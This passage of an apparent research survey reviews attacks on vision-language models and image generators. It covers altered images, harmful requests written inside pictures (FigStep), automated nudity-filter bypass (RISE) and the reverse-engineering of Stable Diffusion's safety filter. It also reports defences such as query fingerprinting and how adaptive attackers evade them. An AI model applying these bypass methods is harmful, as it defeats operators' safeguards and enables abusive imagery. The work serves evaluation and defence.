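The last two columns score the same replies by different criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions resembled the target 97% of the time but mentioned every listed keyword less than half the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate falls from 60% under the looser criterion to 20% under the stricter one. Few of the successes under the looser criterion are accidents. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that hardly affects these six models, scored between 0% and 5% on each, which gives a rough idea of how often the judge reports a resemblance by mistake.

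The lower figures for the Bard study's method are not directly comparable with the original 22%. Dong and colleagues counted any wrong description, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted only descriptions that resembled a chosen picture, which is harder to achieve.

OpenAI's newest models resisted these attacks better than its previous ones. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 between 93% and 98% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and on GPT-6 Astra 40% of the time. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol between these tests, but M-Attack still scored 95% on Grok 4.7 under the new judge, so a stricter judge probably doesn't explain the whole drop. OpenAI may have changed its encoder or how it prepares images, or trained its models on altered pictures, but researchers can't determine which by testing from outside. Anthropic's models became less resistant. M-Attack-V2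 succeeded 67% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

More reasoning gave GPT-5 little protection against M-Attack-V2, which succeeded 100% of the time at the low reasoning setting, 96% at medium and 99% at high. The attack's success rate was 98% on o3, an OpenAI model that can enlarge parts of an image while it reasons. Some of o3's replies mentioned suspicious marks in the picture, and it sometimes zoomed in on them, but its final description still resembled the target. One would expect this if the model reasons from features that the attack has already changed.

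### How visible the changes were

A limit of 16 steps is high for an attack meant to be invisible. With a limit of 8, M-Attack-V2's success rate was 44% on GPT-6 Astra, 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% on Grok 4.7. With a limit of 4, the rates fell to 13%, 20% and 57%.

Zhao and colleagues also showed people 50 images, half of them altered, and asked which ones had been tampered with. At 16 steps, people flagged 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. The paper accurately reports that 58% of the altered images passed a human check, but the difference between the two rates shows that people could clearly see some of the alterations. At 8 steps, people flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. The participants knew they were looking for alterations, so an ordinary user would probably notice fewer.

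### How stable the rates are

The paper reports more than one result for what appears to be the same attack with the same settings. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra is 60% in the main comparison, 68% in a test of different limits and 69% in another series. On GPT-6 Luna, the rates are 76%, 58% and 72%. With 100 pairs, chance can easily move a rate by several points, but it would not usually produce the 18-point gap on GPT-6 Luna. A small difference between two attacks on these models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

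The evidence that M-Attack-V2 outperforms M-Attack is stronger, because Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pairs with every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 53% of the time and M-Attack 28%. M-Attack-V2's success rates were lower than in the main test on all five models, by one percentage point on Grok 4.7 and 15 on GPT-6 Luna, so the original 100 pairs seem to have been somewhat favourable to it.

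Most of these pictures are ordinary photographs. In a separate test on older models, the researchers altered chest X-rays and aerial images so that the models would describe everyday scenes instead. On the X-rays, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-4o, 95% with Gemini 2.5 and 83% with Claude 3.7. An everyday scene described in place of an X-ray would be easy to notice. The test did not try to make a model report the wrong medical finding, which would be more dangerous.

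### Why these images transfer

These results show that an image made to match an embedding often keeps much of its effect on models whose encoders are unknown, although earlier studies of transfer suggested that it should lose its effect when the encoder changes. One possible reason is that some closed models use encoders descended from CLIP or similar to it. Another is that the attack may partly work by drawing a faint image of the target, such as a bus, over the original picture of a dog. Zhao and colleagues observe that the noise in successful images contains clearer shapes from the target, and that targets with one neat object in the middle work best. Any encoder that recognises buses could detect such a shape, whereas a pattern that exploits a quirk of one encoder would not transfer to others.

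The attack's success still depends on the choice of surrogates. Images prepared on one version of CLIP and measured on another had a similarity to the target of 0.24 to 0.61. On DINOv2, a public encoder trained without captions, the similarity was 0.09 to 0.27. Adding two models of other kinds to the CLIP surrogates raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. The 60% rate therefore applies to one group of surrogates and is not an upper limit on how vulnerable the model is.

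In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined why attacks prepared on one encoder often fail on other models. For each pair of models, they identified the fifth of an image's patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA scored 0.11 with each of two versions of CLIP, even though its own encoder is a CLIP model, and SigLIP scored 0.16 with one version and 0.10 with the other. An attack that spoils the regions one encoder relies on may therefore miss those that another model uses. Their attack instead directs the changes towards regions that match a caption of the image, and they report that this transfers better to both open and commercial models.

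Other teams do not always reproduce the results that a method's inventors report. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that *SGHA-Attack* transfers better to open and commercial models than earlier methods. It matches an altered image to several generated pictures of the target concept, using the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its final output. When Zhao and colleagues ran the published code on their six commercial models, it succeeded between 1% and 4% of the time. But the generated pictures were not public, so the rerun used the code's fallback, which replaces them with the single target picture. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original attack, though it shows how hard it is to check an attack without all of its materials.

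### What a wrong description proves

As with classifiers, it is easier to make a model give any wrong answer than a chosen one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this on four small open models, using full access to each model's image encoder. They altered 1,000 photographs and had a language model compare the descriptions. When each pixel value could change by at most about 13 out of 255, the models gave a wrong description at least 93% of the time. They gave the chosen description 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL, 26% on FastVLM and 41% on Granite-Vision.

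Zini and colleagues had access to the encoders, yet their success rates for attacker-chosen descriptions are far below those Zhao and colleagues report for closed models. This gap doesn't show that closed models are weaker, because Zini and colleagues used a simpler attack and a different measure of success. Their judge had to decide whether two descriptions had the same content, while Zhao and colleagues counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success.

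Neither kind of wrong description is a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker alters 100 beach photographs so that the grocer's assistant from the earlier example will describe a pineapple in each, and it does so for 60 of them, a misdescription rate of 60%. The attacker then sends each photograph again with the question "How do I prepare this?" If the assistant refuses nine times out of ten when it is shown a real pineapple, and treats the altered photographs the same way, it will give the recipe for about six of the 60. The jailbreak rate across all 100 photographs is therefore about 6%.

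The second rate could also be zero if the assistant always refuses, or 60% if it never refuses. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they only ask the assistant for descriptions.

For some uses, the attacker only needs the model to misdescribe an image. If a website uses a VLM to check uploads and blocks whatever the model describes as a pineapple, an attacker can alter a picture of a pineapple so that the model describes a beach. The attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal, and if the model misdescribes 60% of the altered pictures, about 60% get through, provided nothing else checks them. Misdescription is also enough to attack a shopping assistant that compares products by their photographs or a program that describes images to blind users.

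### A test that counted harmful replies

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *PBI-Attack*, measured jailbreaks on models they treated as closed: Gemini, GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. They used 520 requests from AdvBench. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the replies under the rules of HarmBench, a standard test for jailbreaks. The average success rate was 67.3%, compared with 15.7% when the researchers sent the requests without an attack. (The paper's conclusion accidentally swaps the 67.3% with the 92.5% average for three open models.)

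PBI-Attack differs from M-Attack in both goal and method. It first prepares an image on an open model, then queries the target repeatedly, changing both the image and the wording of the request. After each round, it keeps the changes that made the replies more toxic according to an automatic scorer. Scoring is one way to turn written replies into numbers that can guide the search. Because replies vary, the researchers sent each candidate ten times and averaged the scores. They used the toxicity score only to guide the search and a different judge to count successes, so the search could not simply exploit the final judge's mistakes.

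The altered image accounts for only part of the effect. Other results in the paper make it possible to estimate how much.

| What the researchers sent | Gemini | GPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 18.2% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| The request with an image from Advimage, an earlier image-only attack | 29.4% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| PBI-Attack, starting from random noise | 52.1% | 48.3% | 50.6% |
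| PBI-Attack, starting from an image prepared on an open model | 71.7% | 63.2% | 67.1% |

On average, the search raised the success rate by about 35 percentage points even when it started from noise, and the prepared image added another 17. The search changed both the text and the image, and Cheng and colleagues do not report results on these models for changing only one, so the figures don't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the image changes. Advimage, which relies on the image alone, added about 11 points on these models, although it succeeded around 80% of the time on the open ones. This broadly agrees with the finding that general image jailbreaks transfer poorly.

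The judge counted 13% to 18% of the unaided attempts as successes. This baseline is surprisingly high, because AdvBench states its harmful requests openly and a commercial model should refuse nearly all of them. The models may have been early versions, or GPT-3.5-turbo may have judged too leniently, in which case the 67.3% is also too high. The increase over the baseline is much too large to be chance, since the standard deviations across three repeats were below five points.

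The researchers say the main drawback is time, since each reply takes several seconds and a run can involve thousands of rounds. An attacker using M-Attack avoids this wait because they send nothing to the target model until the image is finished.

The success rates of PBI-Attack on GPT-4 (63.2%) and M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol (61%) measure different things. PBI-Attack's figure is the share of 520 harmful requests that produced a reply the judge considered harmful, after a long search that also rewrote the text. M-Attack-V2's figure is the share of 100 harmless photographs that the attack got the model to describe somewhat like another harmless photograph, without querying the model beforehand. The similar percentages therefore don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol is about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 was.

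Cheng and colleagues also ran *Jailbreak in Pieces* on open models. It succeeded on their version of LLaVA 83.3% of the time, close to the 87.0% that Shayegani and colleagues had reported. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for it on the closed models. A result there would have tested more directly whether a hidden concept can jailbreak those models.

### What outside tests leave open

If GPT-6 Astra describes the dog correctly, outsiders cannot tell whether the company trained a more robust encoder, resized the image in a way that blurred the changes, or blocked the attack with a separate filter. An attacker may get around resizing by preparing images whose changes survive it, but a better encoder would be harder to overcome. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces, and the same company's chat app may have additional checks.

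Companies can change a hosted model without renaming it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the rates they report may shift as providers update the models. They identify o3 by its release date, so a later team at least knows which version to request, but the main results of PBI-Attack list the targets only as Gemini, GPT-4 and Qwen-VL. Each of those names has covered several models, so nobody can rerun that experiment exactly. The figures are best read as results for the models as they were when tested.

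Language models judged the outcome in all the recent studies whose rates are reported here. In the tests on the six newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol was both a target and the judge. This overlap raises a doubt that an independent judge would have removed, but it doesn't make the results wrong, since comparing two texts is a different task from describing an altered image. In the 1,000-pair test, GPT-6 Astra wrote the keywords for the 900 targets that people had not labelled. Where both human and machine keywords existed, they led to the same decision between 87% and 93% of the time. This supports using machine-written keywords, but it does not show that a person would have agreed with the judge about which replies matched.

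Published tests of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash measure only whether the models misdescribe altered images. The tests do not include Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is a reason not to guess their rates from related models. The tests also do not show whether an altered image can make any of the six models produce content that it would otherwise refuse. Researchers could find out by extending the tests to record each model's replies to a restricted request submitted separately with the altered image, a plain picture of the same subject, and the original photograph.

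## Studies of deployed filters and reports from outside the laboratory

Outsiders can rarely inspect the filters around a commercial model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, was an exception because the code for its explicit-image filter was public. The filter had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did.

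### How the Stable Diffusion filter compared pictures with concepts

The filter checked each finished picture before the user saw it. CLIP's image encoder turned the picture into an embedding, and the filter compared this with 17 stored embeddings, each of which stood for a sensitive concept. The comparison used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, c) = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert},$$

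where $a$ is the picture's embedding and $c$ a stored one. Each concept had its own threshold, and the filter blacked out the picture if any similarity was above its threshold.

Suppose a filter has to block pineapples. In this made-up example, embeddings have only two numbers, the stored embedding for "pineapple" is (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.8.

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "pineapple" | Result |
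|---|---|---|---|
| A single pineapple | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.98 | Blocked, correctly |
| A pine cone | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.85 | Blocked, a false alarm |
| A market stall with one pineapple among many goods | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.49 | Shown, a miss |

No threshold would let the pine cone through and still catch the market stall, because the pine cone scores higher. A threshold of 0.9 would let both through, and a threshold of 0.4 would catch both.

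The picture of the stall scores low because its embedding describes the whole scene, and the pineapple is a small part of it. Rando and colleagues found the same weakness in the real filter. Explicit content often got past it when the picture also contained a lot of unrelated detail, about half the time in one example. They suggest checking the parts of a picture separately.

The real filter also raised false alarms. When the team asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penélope Cruz's. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump closer to one of the blocked concepts, which the filter's designers probably didn't intend.

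The filter also stored embeddings of three other concepts and lowered the thresholds for the 17 main concepts if a picture resembled any of the three. All three described children, so the filter was stricter about sexual content when a picture seemed to show a child. In the toy example, a school might add the concept "classroom" and lower the pineapple threshold to 0.4 for pictures that resemble a classroom. The filter would then catch a pineapple on a distant desk, but it would still miss anything the school had not listed, such as fireworks.

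### Why storing embeddings did not keep the concepts secret

Stable Diffusion's developers published the filter's embeddings but not the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit language. Although a word can't be read directly from its embedding, anyone can test a guess by encoding it with CLIP's public text encoder and checking for a match. Someone who suspected that a filter blocked fruit would need only a list of fruit to test. Attackers recover weak passwords similarly, by trying likely candidates until one produces the stored value.

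The team tried words that such a filter would plausibly contain. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They also recovered two of the three stricter concepts exactly. They later learned that LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, had a list of the concepts in one of its repositories, and the list confirmed that their method had worked.

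All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The team easily generated violent pictures, which no threshold could have blocked because the filter had no concept for violence or gore to compare them with.

Rando and colleagues mainly conclude that developers should document their safety measures. Without documentation, someone building an app on Stable Diffusion might wrongly assume that its safety filter covered violence and not add another check. They recommend that developers publish what a safety measure covers and where it is known to fail, and give people a contact for reporting new problems. They cite the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

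Documentation would have given attackers little help. To move a picture's embedding away from the blocked concepts, the reverse of the matching in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, an attacker needed only the stored embeddings and the public encoder, which anyone could download. Someone running the model on their own computer could also leave out the filter. Hiding the words therefore mainly hindered people who wanted to improve the filter or make up for its gaps. This argument is less convincing for a closed product that also keeps its encoder and stored embeddings secret, though Rando and colleagues criticize secrecy in closed products too, because it could conceal censorship.

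The study gives examples rather than systematic error rates and covers one filter from 2022. It is good evidence of how that filter worked and what it left out, but not of how often current filters miss altered images.

### Whether real attackers optimise images

Rando and colleagues got past the filter by rewording their requests, without optimising any pixels. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers also prefer simple methods. That paper's research team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton.

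Researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search misses incidents reported in other words, so the researchers also examined the records of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The system analyses screenshots with several image classifiers, so it is the kind of target that people who study adversarial examples have in mind.

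In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted websites, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped it on 20. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

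The researchers concluded that these pages probably did not come from gradient calculations, but said they could not be certain. Only the attacker could confirm how an image was made, because this can't be determined from the image alone.

The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had optimised a page so well that the detector confidently classified it as harmless, analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude tricks are common and partly effective, but weaker evidence that optimised images are absent.

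Their economic argument does not depend on the sample. An attacker who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to build a surrogate model. The researchers also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who makes a slightly different point. He says the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable trace, not the optimisation. Free code for computing adversarial examples would therefore remove only a small part of an attacker's costs.

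Large platforms also make query attacks harder than they are in the laboratory. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook looks for automated activity, fake accounts and suspicious behaviour before it uses a classifier to judge a post's content. The check for automated activity may stop a program that sends thousands of nearly identical images, and the sender does not learn which check stopped it.

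Query counts can also mislead about the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, and the detectors returned scores. The winning team used 320 queries, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42. The winners had delayed partly to see how others were doing, so the dates overstate their work. A ranking by queries still leaves out the human expertise behind each query, and the fourth-placed team's thousands of automated queries probably took little effort.

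Later publications mostly support the claim without adding much new evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In many of them, researchers attacked a system without malice, or nobody had an obvious reason to attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses a case from the same catalogue, in which the email security company Proofpoint included its spam model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. Researchers at another security company used these outputs to craft emails that evaded the model. The case shows that a real product can leak the scores that make query attacks practical, but the attackers were again researchers.

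*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) leans more towards treating the threat as real, and mentions over 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector. This figure apparently comes from Apruzzese and colleagues' data, but they described those pages as uncertain cases, most of which did not resemble adversarial examples. The two studies agree that real phishers rely on their knowledge of the field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a second search for such evidence.

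The 2022 evidence also predates chat assistants that accept images. An attacker could now use M-Attack against GPT-6 Astra. M-Attack needs no queries to prepare an image, so a check for repeated queries like Facebook's would not help. Such an attack might also go unreported, because the user and the operator might not notice that the image was altered. However, the economic argument still applies where plain requests work, as they do on many open models.

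IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* describes tests by the nonprofit AI Forensics on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Seven of the nine most popular image editors on the site complied with a direct request to undress a person in a picture. AI Forensics also set up decoy editors that recorded requests without producing images. In seven days, the decoys received more than 1,000 requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were attempts to undress someone. The findings show that people want to misuse image tools and that many open tools let them do so without any attack. The tests did not measure what the same people would try against a product that refused.

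### Requests written inside pictures

If a model refuses a request, an attacker could display the request as words in a picture, which takes no gradients or search. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open VLMs from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM families. Each picture showed a harmful request in plain lettering, and the accompanying text was harmless. They tried each of 500 questions, spread over ten topics, five times. People judged every reply, and an attack counted as a success if any of the five replies was harmful.

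The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions. The increase varied greatly between models. On one version of MiniGPT-4 the rate rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because the model already answered most harmful questions. On CogVLM it rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but the first figure is misleadingly low because CogVLM often responded to typed questions by saying that the image contained no information, and Gong and colleagues did not count those replies as harmful. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for pictures.

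A smaller test on 50 questions better isolates the effect of the picture. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 60% of the questions when the researchers typed all the words that FigStep uses, and to 92% when the sensitive words appeared in the picture instead. For MiniGPT-4, the rate rose from 30% to 90%. Each model received the same information both times, so the difference supports the view that refusals learned from text carry over poorly to images.

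Gong and colleagues also compared plain pictures of words with altered images whose embeddings matched those pictures, a comparison missing from *Jailbreak in Pieces*. They tested both on MiniGPT-4, and the rates are for three of the ten topics.

| Image | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sensitive words, as in *Jailbreak in Pieces* | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| The same, hidden by matching the embedding | 32% | 20% | 30% |
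| The whole request, as in FigStep | 82% | 38% | 86% |
| The same, hidden by matching the embedding | 80% | 38% | 80% |

Hiding the words changed the rate by at most six percentage points and did not consistently raise or lower it, so the embedding match preserved nearly all of the effect. The altered images started from random noise, so this doesn't show that the same match would work with only a small change to an ordinary photograph.

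*Jailbreak in Pieces* did much worse in Gong and colleagues' tests than in Shayegani and colleagues' own tests on LLaVA. Gong and colleagues used a different model and their own questions. They suggest that a picture of only the sensitive words leaves too much of the request in the text.

Gong and colleagues also found that ordinary text-recognition software could read the words in 89% of their pictures. But a language model acting as a filter flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. Attackers therefore have little need to disguise their pictures to get past such filters.

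FigStep was less effective on two commercial models of the time, raising the success rate from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o and from 18% to 34% on its predecessor, GPT-4V. A variant intended to get past OpenAI's text recognition reached 62% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4V. OpenAI has replaced both models several times since, so these rates are a poor guide to its current products.

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, a more recent study of image editors, tested instructions given through marks, arrows and words inside a picture, which current editors are designed to follow. It reports success rates of up to 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. These are maximums, so typical rates may be well below them. As with FigStep, a person looking at the picture could see the instructions.

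### What developers report about image inputs

Companies say they check uploaded images but give outsiders little information for judging those checks. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) relays a BBC report on findings by the security company Mindgard. Mindgard found that slightly changing a popular humorous prompt made ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, produce gory and sexualised pictures, although the prompt did not mention such content. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and also had systems to block uploads that broke its rules. Mindgard found that further small changes to the wording still worked.

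OpenAI's statement confirms that the company checks uploads, but does not give the share of altered images the check catches. Mindgard's finding doesn't give that share either, because it concerns the wording of a prompt. The evidence considered here does not include the system cards that developers published with their 2026 models, or a search of incident databases after 2022. Either could reveal attacks or tests of image inputs that are missing from the other sources.

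### An automated search against commercial image generators

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, a company that sells AI security, attacked commercial image generators through the wording of requests. The results show what a black-box attacker can achieve by querying current products that have several filters, but they do not measure how well altered images work, because a RISE attacker uploads no image.

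Unlike FigStep, which uses a fixed method, RISE searches for one that works. A language model writes general strategies and turns them into requests, and a second model scores the pictures that come back. The first model then revises the more promising strategies. Scores guide the search, as in the query attacks on classifiers, but here they come from the attacker's second model because the product doesn't return any. The team used an open model with its refusals removed to write the requests, and allowed 2,500 queries for the search and another 1,500 to apply the five best strategies.

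The main test counted pictures of nudity, which all the products prohibited. People from the team confirmed the violations.

| Product | Success rate during the search | Success rate with the best strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, 2023) | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google, 2026) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI, 2026) | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Each request produced up to three pictures and counted as a success if at least one broke the rules. The 13.3% is therefore a share of requests, and the share of pictures that broke the rules could be as low as 4.4% if each successful request produced only one such picture. The GPT-Image-2 rate is based on about 16 successful requests out of 500, all generated from five strategies, so another search could easily give a noticeably different result. Rates for four other kinds of content ranged from under 1% to 47%, but the annotators agreed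 less about what counted as a violation in those categories.

These rates look low compared with earlier claims. RPG-RT, an earlier method, had a reported success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it, NudeNet, the detector it relies on, counted 17 of 33 requests as successes. A judge they had calibrated against human labels found violations in only 3 of 990 pictures. Comparing requests with pictures exaggerates the difference, but three pictures can account for at most three successful requests.

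The detectors missed violations and also flagged harmless pictures. On pictures from DALL·E 3, NudeNet found 8% of the violations that people had identified. InternVL2 found 79%, but about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were not violations. All these pictures had passed DALL·E 3's own filters, so they were probably harder than average for any detector. An attack guided by such a detector can produce harmless pictures that the detector wrongly flags.

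Kharlapenko and colleagues stood to benefit from finding that competing methods performed poorly, and they acknowledge that their reproductions of those methods may be weaker than the originals. Their annotators also agreed only moderately on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57, well below the agreement Shayegani and colleagues reported for text replies.

Press coverage applied one product's result to others. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) gives 13% for OpenAI's generators in general, and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* gives about 13% for products from both OpenAI and Google. The figure applies only to DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three, and is four times the rate for GPT-Image-2.

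White Circle tested newer versions after finishing the preprint. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, the success rate was 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, more than double the rates for their predecessors. Watson reports that White Circle suggested more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have prioritized capability over safeguards. White Circle has not tested either explanation.

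## Tests of defences

The operator of a multimodal model can try to stop an attacker who is still sending queries, weaken the effect of an altered image when it arrives, or check requests and answers for restricted content. Researchers have tested all three approaches, and several defences looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them.

### Limiting what attackers can learn

The simplest defence is to return less information. Hiding the scores greatly slowed Ilyas and colleagues' attack, but newer label-only attacks are much faster. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested several label-only attacks on the classifier ResNet-50. The fastest, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries to get a wrong label with changes of about 8 out of 255 steps. Part of the speedup comes from an easier goal, since any wrong label counted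 as a success.

An upload filter can hide its scores, but users can still see whether it blocked their picture, and that is enough information for some attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated text attack that uses only whether a safety classifier flagged each attempt. It got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. The attack uses no images, so it doesn't show how well image filters would resist similar attacks, but it is a reason not to rely on hiding scores as a defence.

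Limits on the number of queries can also fail to stop an attack. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photographs to one album and Twitter allows 2,400 posts a day, so the RayS attack would stay within both limits. A much lower limit would inconvenience ordinary users, and an attacker could still divide the queries among several accounts.

### Recognising near-identical images

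Query attacks send many slightly different versions of the same picture, which few ordinary users do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this by recording past queries. Its detector compared each query only with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account when it found an attack. In *Blacklight* (2020), Li, Shan and colleagues found that the 2019 detector flagged under 2% of the queries in attacks on CIFAR-10. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded at least 78% of the time.

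Blacklight, their own detector, compares each image with those from all accounts. To do this quickly, it reduces every image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds each colour value coarsely, so that 98 and 103 might both become 100. Very small changes disappear.
2. It arranges the values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time.
3. It puts the contents of each window through a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input but otherwise looks random.
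4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier images and flags the new image if more than 25 numbers match any one of them.

Suppose an image has six values, which after rounding are 100, 100, 50, 200, 200 and 50. Windows of three values give four hashes, for (100, 100, 50), (100, 50, 200), (50, 200, 200) and (200, 200, 50). An attacker who changes the last value to 100 changes only the last window, so three of the four hashes still match. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Blacklight's windows of 20 values give 3,053 hashes. Changing one value affects at most 20 of these hashes, whereas a different photograph usually shares very few of them. The defender also adds a secret value to the hash function, so attackers cannot calculate which windows will be in the fingerprint.

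Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four classifiers. It detected all the attacks before they succeeded. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

| Attack | Share of the attack's queries flagged | Average number of queries before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, with scores | 97.6% | 3 |
| Natural evolution strategies, labels only | 95.2% | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 94.9% | 48 |
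| ECO | 99.9% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 98.3% | 7 |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is weak evidence that it stops the label-only version of natural evolution strategies, because fewer than half of those attacks on ImageNet finished within that many queries even without a defence. Blacklight needs few resources to run, as the fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes.

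Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images, but the images came from standard test collections, in which near-duplicates are rare. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. People often send a chat assistant the same photograph again with another question, and thousands may upload the same meme. Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their figure doesn't show how often Blacklight would wrongly flag these users' images.

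Blacklight's developers tested it against attackers who knew about it and tried to disguise their queries with noise or other changes. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged at least one query in every successful attack, which is a weaker result than preventing those attacks from succeeding. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, that attackers who adapt to Blacklight and similar detectors can raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

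Newer detectors try to close this gap. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack still succeeded against its detector, but only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that this defeats the purpose of the attack. The argument is fair if a person will look at the image, but an attacker who only wants to get past an automatic filter may not mind the noise.

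Defenders can also make the comparison stricter, but this causes more false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on how many attack queries such detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. When Blacklight required more than 15 matching hashes to flag a query, instead of 25, it caught more of the attacks that allowed large changes to the image, but its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from about zero to 0.74%.

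No detector of this kind can stop an image that the attacker prepared entirely on surrogate models, as in M-Attack.

### Why flagged queries can matter more than the total

Most studies measure the cost of a query attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because a platform treats a holiday photograph differently from a picture that its filter flags as forbidden. They write the cost as

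$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the filter flags, $c_0$ the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one. The extra cost comes from penalties. Under the Meta policy they cite, seven violations led to a one-day restriction on posting and ten to a 30-day restriction. From such rules, they estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

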